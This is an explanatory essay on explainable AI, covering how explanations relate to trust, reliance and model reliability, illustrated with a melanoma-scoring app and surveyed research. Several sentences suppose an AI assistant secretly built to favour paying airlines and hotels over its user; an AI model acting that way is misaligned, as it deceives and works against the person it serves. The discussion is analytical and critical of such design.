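# Why AI explanations should show how reliable a model is, and why they fail to do so for general audiences

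## What trust, reliability and explanation mean here

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s and revived with modern machine learning, in which a program (the model) learns its behaviour from many examples. Even a model's engineers often cannot say why a particular input led to a particular output. One of the most common reasons researchers give for wanting explanations is trust. Most people cannot check an AI system's answers themselves, and an explanation might help them see which answers they should believe.

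Suppose a person with no medical training notices a dark mole and photographs it with a skin-cancer app. The app returns a score of 82 out of 100 for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It also shows the photograph with one edge of the mole highlighted in red. According to the caption, the red areas mattered most to the result. The person has to decide whether to see a doctor, and how soon.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 members of the public in the UK a screen much like this one. It had a close-up image of a skin lesion, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a heat map, and a second score for how familiar the image was to the model.

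### Reliability

Reliability means how often a model's outputs are right under the conditions in which people use it. On test images from the same curated collection as its training data, the model behind the panel scores a melanoma higher than an ordinary mole in about 95 of 100 pairs. That figure may not hold for a phone picture taken in a badly lit bathroom. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that the performance of skin-cancer classifiers varies substantially across datasets and settings, so a laboratory figure is sometimes only weak evidence of an app's reliability.

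How often a model is right overall (model-level reliability) also differs from how likely one particular output is to be right (case-level reliability). In an invented example, an app assesses 100 photographs of moles. Eighty are sharp, and it gets 78 of those right. The other 20 are blurred or full of hair, and it gets 12 of those right. The app is right 90% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time for people whose photographs are blurred or full of hair. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that does no better than a coin toss overall but errs in a pattern. Someone who knows the pattern still has grounds to believe some of its outputs more than others.

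Some interfaces include a number meant to track how reliable the model is on a particular case. In Ventura and colleagues' panel, the familiarity score reflects how consistently the model's internal processing of an image matches its processing of similar training images. One of their cases combined a melanoma score of 98 with a familiarity score of 11, which is a near-certain prediction for an image unlike most of the training data. The skin-cancer interface in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) had a comparable "confidence score", where 100 meant that similar data had very likely been used to develop the system and 0 meant that it very likely had not. Familiarity is only a proxy for reliability, since a model can be wrong about a familiar kind of mole. The name "confidence score" is also unfortunate, because a user could easily think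 it means the melanoma score.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that much later work builds on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. It also quotes the most widely used definition from research on organisations, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Together, these definitions make trust a user's belief that the model will do what they rely on it to do, and a willingness to bear the risk that it will not. The person with the mole trusts the app if they expect its score to be about right and would put off seeing a doctor because of a low score.

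Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, use the word trust only for situations in which something can go wrong. Someone who tries the mole-scoring app on a stock photograph has nothing at stake, so they would call that person's attitude confidence. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues describe trust as trust in a "contract", meaning something specific that the user expects the system to do. A person might trust the app to score moles but not trust it with the photographs. For reliability, the contract that matters is that the system's outputs are correct.

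Reliance is acting on the output, such as booking the appointment because the score was 82. Researchers can observe reliance, but they have to learn about trust from what people report about themselves. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) therefore warns that researchers risk confusing the two, and says that questionnaires suit trust while behavioural measures suit reliance. A person can have one without the other. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may also have little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway. Someone facing a four-month wait for a dermatologist could be in that position.

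Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong. For example, the app scores a melanoma at 8 and the person cancels an appointment. Under-reliance is rejecting the model when it is right, as when the app scores the same melanoma at 92 and the person dismisses such apps as nonsense. The older literature on automation calls these failures misuse and disuse, respectively. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

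To avoid both failures, users need some ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. A person who follows every output of a very accurate app will do well most of the time, but Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying and would follow the app's errors just as readily.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation here is any information a user gets about why a model gave an output or why the output is correct, a definition broad enough to cover the experiments.

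Feature attribution assigns each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. The parts might be income and debts for a loan model, or pixels for a photograph. Colouring the pixels by their numbers produces a heat map, or saliency map. Ventura and colleagues used a method called Integrated Gradients. In its usual form, it starts from a blank image, turns it step by step into the real one, and measures at each step how sensitive the model's score is to each pixel. A pixel's contribution is the change in its value from blank to real, multiplied by its average sensitivity along the way. The contributions add up to the difference between the two images' scores. A red edge on the mole therefore means that those pixels affected the score, not that the cancer is there.

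Example-based explanations show items from the training data that resemble the user's input or that influenced the output. The skin app might show five training photographs, all of melanomas. *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) presents mock-ups of this kind of explanation for Merlin, a bird identification app, along with heat maps and two related kinds, concept-based and prototype-based. A concept-based explanation lists named features, such as a long beak, that count for or against the output. A prototype-based explanation draws boxes around regions of the user's photograph and pairs each region with a similar-looking part of a training photograph.

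A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually a small one, that would have changed the output. An example is "With a smoother border, this mole would have scored 30." This type of explanation suits decisions that people want to reverse, such as a refused loan, better than it suits assessments of moles.

Written rationales give reasons in ordinary language. *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) describes rationale generation, a technique that produces text as if a human had performed the action and spoken their thoughts aloud. The study used three simulated robots that crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. All three used the same learned decision rule and took the same sequence of actions. One gave reasons in plain English, another only announced each move, and the third showed the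 numerical values that had determined the choice. Users could therefore form different impressions of robots that behaved identically.

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce written explanations without any special technique. A user who asks one about a mole usually gets an answer with supporting detail. Many recent models also generate lengthy reasoning before the answer, and users see some of it, though it may be summarized first. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers of chat interfaces to show users a summary of the reasoning, as ChatGPT does, instead of the raw version.

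### Describing the model and defending the answer

An explanation of an AI output can describe the model or argue that the output is correct. "The score rose because of the pixels along the left edge" describes the model. "Melanomas often have irregular borders, and this mole has one" argues for the output, and a doctor could make the same argument without a model. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) treat the supporting detail in chatbot answers as an argument for why the answer is correct, and do not assume that it describes how the model arrived there. An output can be wrong even when the description of the model is accurate, and a medically sound argument may have nothing to do with what produced the model's score.

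A description of the model may not be true of it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility in this sense is independent of whether the model was correct. If the mole's score came mostly from a ruler beside it in the photograph, a heat map highlighting the mole's ragged border would be plausible but unfaithful. A heat map highlighting the ruler would look absurd, but it would be faithful and much more useful to the user.

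A reader can't tell which kind of map it is by looking at it more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers test faithfulness on the model itself, for instance by erasing the supposedly important parts of the input and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is probably impossible, because any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input.

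An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map rigged to highlight random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The map always misrepresents how the model reached its output, but users who judged the output by how sensible the map looked would make better decisions. Such a map is diagnostic, meaning that it tends to look different for right and wrong outputs.

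Displayed reasoning is the hardest kind of explanation to classify, because it reads like a record of the process and often works as an argument too. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard while their memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write down intermediate results, leave out much of the mental work, and perhaps use a private shorthand, so an outsider might well misread the board. A language model similarly generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and only the text so far carries over from one step to the next. Levy and colleagues therefore distinguish the tokens, which help produce the answer, from the English meaning that a reader finds in them. They argue that this meaning is not a faithful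 explanation, however logical it looks.

### Who counts as a lay user

A lay user lacks knowledge of both machine learning and the task, as the person with the mole typically does. A dermatologist using the same app knows the task but may know nothing about machine learning, while an engineer at the company that built it is likely to know machine learning but not dermatology. Because of such differences, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* to "layperson" and "end user" as catch-all labels. Doctors and patients are both end users of a diagnostic tool, but they need different things from it. The paper also counts lived experience as knowledge. The person with the mole may know that it has grown since the summer, which a single photograph cannot show.

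The two gaps come apart among real users. The 20 Merlin users whom Kim and colleagues interviewed for *Help Me Help the AI* filled every combination of low, medium and high knowledge of birds and of AI. Two were experienced with birds and knew little or nothing about AI, two worked with AI daily and were beginners or less with birds, and three ranked low on both. (The researchers chose people for variety, so the counts are no guide to how common each type is.)

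A user without some knowledge of machine learning may take the heat map for a picture of where the cancer is. A user who reads the map correctly but knows nothing about skin still cannot tell whether a ragged border is a good reason for a high score. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues illustrate this second problem with a small decision tree, a model that amounts to a short series of yes-or-no questions. A layperson can follow every step of the tree on an expert task and still have no grounds for trusting it, because they don't already know what good reasoning about that task looks like. Most of the evidence on appropriate reliance concerns people in roughly this position. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

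### The claim as a chain

Explanations can help users judge how far to trust a model only if the model's reliability, in general or on the case at hand, affects the explanation, users notice the difference, and their trust rises or falls to match. For example, the skin app's model might handle blurred photographs badly, so that when someone submits one, the glow lands on hair and background skin. The person would then notice that this is odd and put less weight on the score.

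Researchers often state the idea in a weaker or more general form. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues write that explanations "in principle" provide clues about whether outputs are reliable. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues write that explanations should increase trust in a trustworthy system and distrust in an untrustworthy one. On that reading, an explanation that makes everybody trust the app more has failed unless the app deserved more trust from everybody.

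The first step depends on the model and the method of explanation. It fails if the glow falls on the mole whether or not the score is right. The second step depends on the user, who needs some of the knowledge that lay users lack. If both steps succeed, the resulting trust can be warranted, meaning that the model's trustworthiness caused it, and perhaps also calibrated, meaning that its level matches the model's reliability. Even then, the person has to act on it, and someone who rightly distrusts a low score may still skip the doctor because the appointment costs a day's pay.

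## Why trust should follow reliability

The person with the mole can act on the app's score or ignore it, and both choices carry a risk. Simple arithmetic shows why the choice should depend on how reliable the app is.

### The acceptance threshold

Suppose that acting on an output gains the user *b* if the output is right and costs them *c* if it is wrong, and that not using the output is worth *v*. All three are in the same units, which could be money, days of good health or anything else the user cares about. If the output is right with probability *r*, acting on it is worth *rb* − (1 − *r*)*c* on average. That is more than *v* only when

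*r* > (*c* + *v*) / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose *b* = 1, *c* = 4 and *v* = 0, so that a wrong output does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and ignoring the model changes nothing. The threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. Following a model that is right 90% of the time yields 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5 per decision. Following a model that is right 70% of the time yields 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. People who follow the second model end up worse off than if they had ignored it, even though it is right more than twice as often as it is wrong.

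Suppose a user meets the two models equally often. Accepting everything yields 0 on average, because the gains from one model cancel the losses from the other, and refusing everything also yields 0. A user whose trust follows reliability accepts the 90% model and refuses the 70% model, which yields +0.5 half the time and 0 the other half, or 0.25 per decision on average. This gain comes entirely from knowing which model is which, so the user can gain at most 0.25 per decision from that knowledge.

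Reliability can also vary within a single model. The invented app described earlier was right on 78 of 80 sharp photographs and on 12 of 20 that were blurred or full of hair. With the same gains and losses, following all 100 scores yields 90 − 10 × 4 = 50, while following only the scores for sharp photographs yields 78 − 2 × 4 = 70. Someone who knew only that the app was right 90% of the time, which is above the threshold, would follow every score and end up with 20 less than someone who followed only the scores for sharp photographs.

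The threshold depends on the user's circumstances as well as on the size of the loss. If missing a melanoma is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the doctor, *c* is 99 and the threshold is 0.99, so a low score that is 90% likely to be right is not enough reason to stay at home. If a good alternative is available, such as an appointment tomorrow, *v* rises. With *b* at 1 and *c* at 4, raising *v* from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. For someone with a four-month wait and nobody else to ask, *v* might be −1, which lowers the threshold to 0.6. Two people can therefore make opposite decisions about the same app and both be reasonable. A designer who doesn't know what is at stake for each user can't set the threshold for them, and would do better to show how reliable the output is.

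All of this assumes that an output is either right or wrong and that the user knows what they stand to gain or lose. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many decisions are not like this. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was reliable about distance, which was not the hiker's main problem.

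Benk and Sokol distinguish "small-world" problems, where the options and their possible consequences are known, from "large-world" problems, where they are not. They argue that expected-value reasoning applies only to small worlds. They make the same criticism of a more elaborate decision-theoretic account of reliance by Guo and colleagues (2024), which assumes known utilities and an ideally rational user. But they accept that matching trust to reliability is useful for well-defined decisions.

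Whether a mole is a melanoma is a well-defined question that a biopsy can usually settle. The user doesn't know the odds that the app is right, but somebody could find them out. A chatbot's advice on whether to leave a marriage may be wise or unwise, but it has no obvious *r* for trust to follow, so the argument from the threshold does not apply to it.

### Warranted trust

A user cannot observe *r* directly, so to apply the threshold they have to go by how far they trust the model. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues' definitions connect that trust to the model's actual capability. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract, the specific thing a user expects of it, if it can keep that contract. The user's trust is warranted if the model's capability causes that trust, so that some change in the capability would change the trust.

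On this view, all trust in AI is trust in some contract, so people who discuss trust should say which contract they mean. The paper quotes the researcher Robert Hoffman, who trusts his word processor with simple documents but expects it to crash on long ones. Asking him whether he trusts the program in general would get no useful answer. The contract also determines which capability trust has to follow.

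Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues use a polished interface to illustrate unwarranted trust. Good models and polished interfaces tend to go together because a company with a large budget can afford both, but the interface does not make the model accurate. If a user trusts a model because its interface looks professional, they would trust a much worse model behind the same interface just as much. Their trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent.

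The example suggests a test in which researchers measure users' trust, change how trustworthy the model is, and then measure trust again. They could handicap the model, improve its predictions or replace it with an oracle that is always right. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. For example, users of the skin app might rate their trust at 7 out of 10 on average when the app is right 90% of the time. If the researchers substitute a model that is right 60% of the time, change nothing else, and find that the average rating falls only to 6.9, then hardly any of the original trust depended on the model's accuracy.

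In this test, trust should move in the same direction as the model's capability, so a large change is not enough by itself. Participants may also lower their trust simply because they find out which outputs were wrong. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues call trust that comes from a model's behaviour extrinsic, and trust that comes from its reasoning intrinsic. To attribute a change in trust to the explanation, researchers would have to withhold the correct answers and compare users who saw the explanation with users who did not. Jacovi and colleagues describe methods for checking whether trust is warranted as underdeveloped.

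### Warranted trust and calibrated trust

Trust can match a model's reliability without being caused by it, so "calibrated" trust is worth distinguishing from "warranted" trust. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues treat the two as more or less the same idea.

Measures of calibration usually compare how much a user trusts a system with how trustworthy it is. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust calibration, subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. The user counts as well calibrated if the difference is within a set tolerance, as over-trusting if it is above that range, and as under-trusting if it is below. The designer can set a tighter tolerance where the risks are higher. The difference is worth measuring, but a single measurement doesn't show why the user trusts the system as much as they do.

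Suppose a man trusts every app on his phone at 0.9, on a scale where 1 means certainty that the output is right. He installs a skin app that is right 90% of the time, so he is perfectly calibrated, but only by luck. An update then reduces the app's accuracy to 70%. His trust stays at 0.9, so he now over-trusts the app by 0.2. With the gains and losses used above, he goes from gaining 0.5 per decision on average to losing 0.5.

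Trust can also be warranted but badly calibrated. Suppose a woman's trust is 0.98 while the app is right 90% of the time, and her trust falls to 0.85 after the update. Her trust is at least partly warranted, because it fell in response to the decline in accuracy. But 0.85 is still above the threshold of 0.8, so she keeps following the app and loses the same amount as the man. When both models are in use, a user earns the 0.25 per decision only if their trust responds to reliability and ends up on the correct side of their threshold.

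Ferrario (2026) makes a similar distinction about reliance in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays for signs of COVID-19. Bob's reliance is appropriate if he follows the system when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong, though he might do this by accident. Ferrario calls reliance "calibrated" only if it rests on the system's objective capabilities, which is much closer to what Jacovi and his colleagues mean by "warranted". Readers therefore need to check whether a claim about calibration concerns the level of trust, its cause or both.

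When conditions change, warranted trust is more useful than trust that was right by luck. Companies update their models, and users take photographs in worse light than the developers expected. Users whose trust was right by luck have no way to adjust it to these changes.

### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Increasing users' trust does not necessarily help them, although papers on explainable AI often say that explanations should increase it. In the two-model example, suppose users accept half of the outputs from each model, and a new explanation leads them to accept 80% from each. The extra gains from the 90% model exactly cancel the extra losses from the 70% model, so the average stays at 0, even though a questionnaire would show a large increase in trust. If weak models were more common than strong ones, the explanation would do net harm.

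An explanation could be valuable without changing average trust. If users went from accepting half of each model's outputs to accepting 75% of the good model's and 25% of the bad model's, they would still accept half of all outputs. But they would now earn 0.125 per decision, half of what they would earn if they could tell the two models apart perfectly. Ventura and colleagues write that interventions in high-stakes settings depend on users recognising when a system is more and less reliable and adapting to it, not on shifting average trust.

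Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues want explanations to increase distrust of untrustworthy models. A user who distrusts a model, in their sense, believes that it may fail to keep the contract and therefore refuses to be vulnerable to it, which is more than an absence of trust. This distrust is warranted if the model's actual incapacity causes it. A person who dismisses all medical apps as nonsense, and happens to have installed a bad one, is right to dismiss it, but their distrust is unwarranted because they would have dismissed a good one too.

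Warranted distrust counts as a success because a model that keeps every relevant contract may be too hard to build. People can still get a lot out of an imperfect model if they know when to disregard it. In the example of the 100 photographs, a user who distrusted the app on blurred pictures did better than one who always trusted it, without needing a better app. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), people can blindly accept or completely reject even a perfectly safe system if nobody understands it.

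Increasing trust may remain a goal partly because it suits the people who build and promote these systems. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) notes that some empirical research treats trust mainly as a driver of adoption, and warns that companies could use the findings to add features that induce trust whether or not it is appropriate. Low trust is a problem only if the systems deserve more trust than they get. *Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues) criticises efforts by public bodies and technology companies to repair a "public trust deficit" in medical AI as ineffective at best.

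### Whether trust in AI is more than reliance

Many philosophers would say that this argument is about reliance, and that trust is something else. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) survey the dispute and describe the standard view that trust is reliance plus an "extra factor". For example, patients rely on a doctor's knowledge, and they also expect the doctor to act in their interests. Some philosophers take the extra factor to be goodwill towards the person who trusts, and others take it to be a commitment that the trusted person ought to honour and can be blamed for breaking.

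*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan grants that users can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he argues that it cannot betray anyone, because it has no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility. People are disappointed when a lift breaks down or a computer won't start, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. Ryan also borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him while the sanctions last, but would be unwise to trust him.

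In Ryan's view, calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who make and deploy it. If a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, for example, the manufacturer should not be able to blame the car.

Alvarado (2023), in *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, agrees that trust between people is a poor model for trust in AI, but argues that AI is suited to one kind of trust only, epistemic trust. People give epistemic trust to something strictly for its capacity to provide information or knowledge. Because AI is above all a technology for extending what people can know, he argues, users should judge it by that capacity. On this view, the warmth patients hope for in a doctor is irrelevant to whether they should believe a melanoma score. Alvarado leaves open whether AI systems have earned even epistemic trust.

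This seems right for the skin app, which only provides a number. It is less convincing for systems that act on a user's behalf. Manzini and colleagues argue that justified trust in an AI assistant requires both competence and alignment with the user's values and interests. They apply both conditions to the company behind the assistant too. In one of their examples, a user believes that an assistant books holidays to suit them, but its designers have made it favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. Even if every booking went through without error, the user would have good reason to feel cheated.

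Fairness raises a different difficulty. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that predicts who is a criminal from facial features, with a reported accuracy of 95%. They call it reliable but say that nobody should trust it, because a judge who sentenced people by the shape of their noses would violate their rights. This objection would apply even to a more accurate network, so it does not depend on whether the 95% would hold up in a real courtroom. If *b* and *c* are the judge's gains and losses, the threshold calculation also misses the problem, because it leaves out the losses of the person who goes to prison.

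The idea of contracts can account for much of this. Accuracy, fairness and loyalty to the user's interests are separate contracts, and a system can keep one and break another, so warranted trust in the network's accuracy would not be a reason to trust its fairness. However, the idea cannot provide someone to blame, and Ryan's point stands there. Some philosophers in Durán and Pozzi's survey respond that the people who build the system bear the obligation, or are the ones being trusted. But developers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do.

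Ferrario tries to avoid the dispute by treating trust as a property of reliance. The less effort a user puts into checking a system, and the more they expect to gain from it, the more they trust it. In his example, Bob reads the manual, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a custom interface before he accepts a result. His colleagues rely on the same system just as appropriately with far less effort, and so with more trust. This account does not depend on goodwill and gives researchers something to measure. It fits lay users less well, because many of them skip checking only because they have no way to do it.

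The disagreement extends beyond philosophy. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics, found that technical, psychological, ethical and social ideas of trustworthiness overlap and sometimes conflict. Justified reliance on a system's reliability was only one of several themes. But Durán and Pozzi report that every position that allows for trust in AI requires some form of reliability. Those who reject the word "trust" still expect people to rely on AI, and a person who relies on the skin app without trusting it is harmed just as much when it is wrong.

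The extra factors matter to a lay user partly because they affect reliability. If the company behind the skin app earned a fee for every referral to a private clinic, it might tune the model to produce high scores. More of those scores would be false alarms, which a careful measurement of reliability would detect. If the company instead sold the photographs to advertisers, the scores could remain just as accurate. Users would need to know about the sale, but an explanation of a melanoma score is unlikely to include that information.

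## Whether justified trust needs an explanation at all

People often have good reason to trust things they don't understand. Few passengers know how a lift's brakes work, but that doesn't matter as long as inspectors test the brakes. If trust only has to follow reliability, good test results might justify trust in an AI system too. Several philosophers have argued on these grounds that demands for explainable AI are misguided.

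### The case for a good test record

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, surveys the arguments against requiring explanations, then disagrees with them. One of the best known is Alex John London's 2019 argument about medical AI. Doctors often don't know why a treatment works. For example, they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. People in general are also poor at explaining their own decisions, so London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. He argues that where the causes of a disease are poorly understood, putting explainability ahead of accuracy can harm patients, because a less accurate system misses more disease and sends more people for needless tests.

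Suppose a clinic can choose between an opaque skin-diagnosis model that is right on 95 of every 100 patients and a simple, readable one that is right on 90. Choosing the readable model adds five errors per 100 patients. To make up for that, the clinic's doctors would have to use its explanations to catch at least five more errors per 100 patients than they would with the opaque model, without overruling any correct outputs.

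London's argument depends on a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear one. If a readable model is just as accurate as an opaque one, the argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque model.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) challenges three reasons for wanting explanations, one of which is that people need them to justify believing an output. Krishnan answers with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, someone with good eyesight is justified in believing there is a tree outside the window even if they know nothing about the retina.

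Another reason to want explanations is that they might expose discrimination. Krishnan replies that statistics on a system's outcomes can do this without showing how the system works. For example, a company could find out whether its skin app misses more melanomas on dark skin by counting the missed cases.

The last reason is that people need explanations to reconcile their own judgement with the system's. Krishnan thinks they only need to know which features the system considered. Buijsman finds this unlikely, because experiments that showed people the importance of each feature produced little or no improvement in their decisions.

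### Computational reliabilism

The most developed version of this position is computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek first proposed for computer simulations. Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. On their view, a doctor can justifiably trust the chemotherapy dose an AI system recommends because the system is a reliable process, even if nobody can follow how it arrived at the dose.

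The theory requires much more than a high test score. Durán and Pozzi sort the evidence into three groups of "reliability indicators". The first group is technical and includes data quality and the methods used to validate the model. The second concerns the science behind the system, such as whether it draws on sound medical knowledge. The third comes from how researchers and regulators debate and test the system's outputs.

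Durán and Pozzi illustrate such debate with BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified baricitinib as a promising treatment for the effects of COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the team behind the system then advised caution for those patients. The exchange improved the grounds for believing the output without anyone having to look inside the model.

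Durán and Pozzi also doubt that explanations could justify trust any better. Researchers often explain an opaque model with a second, simpler program that is supposed to describe it. Users then need a reason to believe that this description is correct. If that reason comes from a third program, they need a reason to believe the third, and so on. The regress stops only when people can inspect a program directly or decide to trust one without further justification.

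This objection does not rule out explanations, because researchers can check an explanation method against the model itself with the erasure tests described earlier. But people would then be trusting the method because of its test record, which is the same basis on which reliabilists say they should trust the model.

Computational reliabilism has its own problem with missing evidence. Durán and Pozzi concede that researchers are unlikely to have every relevant indicator for a system, so they can give too much weight to the few they have. They call this the "tyranny of the few" and say it is unclear how many indicators would be enough. The problem is worse for a lay user, who may see only the indicators a company chose to advertise.

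### Which kinds of trust need an explanation

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI do not require explainability, although some other kinds plausibly do.

In a radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron starts with simple reliance and imagines someone who finds an alien device in a field. The device turns out to be very good at recommending recipes they like. Long experience of how well it works would be enough for them to reasonably rely on it, even if it were impossible to explain in principle.

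Baron then considers moderate kinds of trust, which go beyond reliance. A user might stop questioning whether to use the system, or give it authority to make certain decisions, as people give a lawyer power of attorney. Evidence that the system works well over time can support these attitudes too.

Stronger kinds of trust involve the other party's motives. Someone who asks a neighbour to feed their cat may expect the neighbour to do it out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. To trust the neighbour in this way, they need some understanding of why the neighbour acts. Baron thinks an AI system would have to be explainable for anyone to reasonably trust it like this. But Baron also thinks that current systems lack the mental states that goodwill requires, and that trusting them in this way would therefore be a mistake.

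Baron does think explanations make a system easier to rely on, and that people sometimes need them for other purposes. Someone who receives a large welfare debt calculated by an AI system can't challenge the debt if the only reason they're given is that the system calculated it.

Baron claims that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning past experience that supports predictions about how it will behave. Ning Fan disagreed in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025), arguing that people cannot appropriately trust opaque AI systems. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, replied that Baron's case is stronger than Fan holds.

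Experience with the alien device supports predictions only while the device and the requests stay much the same. People know enough about ladders to distrust a rusty one, even if it has never collapsed. They know much less about what would make an opaque model fail, so they have less warning when its record may no longer be a good guide. That is a reason to test opaque systems more widely and to be careful with them in new conditions, but it doesn't seem to be a reason never to trust them.

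### Explanations and monitoring

Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), define trust in a system as relying on it with little or no monitoring. On their account, explainability fosters trust in an AI system only if it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief leads the user to monitor it less. The belief must also be warranted, meaning that it depends on how trustworthy the system really is.

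They describe four doctors who use the same medical AI. One has used it many times, learned its patterns of error and talked to the engineers about how it works, and so has good reason to check it very little. A more careful colleague also has good reason to believe the system is useful, but keeps checking it for obvious mistakes. An enthusiast has stopped checking because other doctors praised the system or because it is easy to use. A sceptic who started the job a few days ago has no opinion of it yet and checks everything. Only the first doctor has the kind of trust that explanations are supposed to foster.

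Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations foster justified trust. An explanation does not measure a model's reliability, and researchers can measure reliability without one. A doctor who studies the explanation of a suspicious output is also monitoring the system, and so trusting it less, in their sense. Explanations can help engineers find and fix faults, but the improved model's test results, not the explanations, justify trusting it. They add that nobody is justified in treating an explainable model tested on limited data as more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded on many more, and more varied, cases.

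They do see a role for explanations when a patient has to trust a doctor who uses AI. In their example, an experienced dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancer. The dermatologist hesitates because the system is on average more accurate than doctors with that much experience. A heat map shows that the pixels that most influenced the system's answer lie far from the lesion. The dermatologist concludes that these pixels are very unlikely to be related to cancer and overrules the system. The explanation may have made the doctor and AI together more reliable, even though the AI itself is unchanged. The public can therefore have better reason to trust AI-assisted medicine if some doctors don't fully trust the AI.

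The person with the mole has no such partner when they use an app at home. They might notice if a heat map highlighted the bathroom tiles, but in less obvious cases they would lack the background knowledge that the dermatologist used to judge the explanation.

Ferrario and Loi also suggest that explainability can serve as a proxy for the reliability of a doctor-AI pair, since data on how well particular pairs perform are hard to get. That would be reasonable only if explanations improve the decisions these pairs make. Ferrario and Loi present their argument as a priori and call for experiments to test it.

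### Accurate systems and poor decisions

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but argues that an accurate model does not guarantee good outcomes because a person usually makes the final decision using its output. People may ignore a good system or follow it carelessly, and either can leave them no better off.

Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They answered, saw the output of an AI system that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their answer. He reports that they were right 55.5% of the time without the system and 53.9% with it. He attributes this to people keeping their own answer 72% of the time when they disagreed with the system.

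That explanation is incomplete. In a task with two possible answers, people who switch to the AI's answer in a random 28% of disagreements should gain 28% of the gap in accuracy between themselves and the AI. Here the gap is 30.5 percentage points, so the gain should have been about 8.5. If the two percentages are comparable, people must have switched too often when the AI was wrong, because stubbornness alone would not have lowered their accuracy.

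In Dell'Acqua (2022), 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 75% accurate did better overall than those whose system was 85% accurate. Those with the more accurate system also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests that it made them less careful. More experienced recruiters did better with the less accurate system and worse with the more accurate one.

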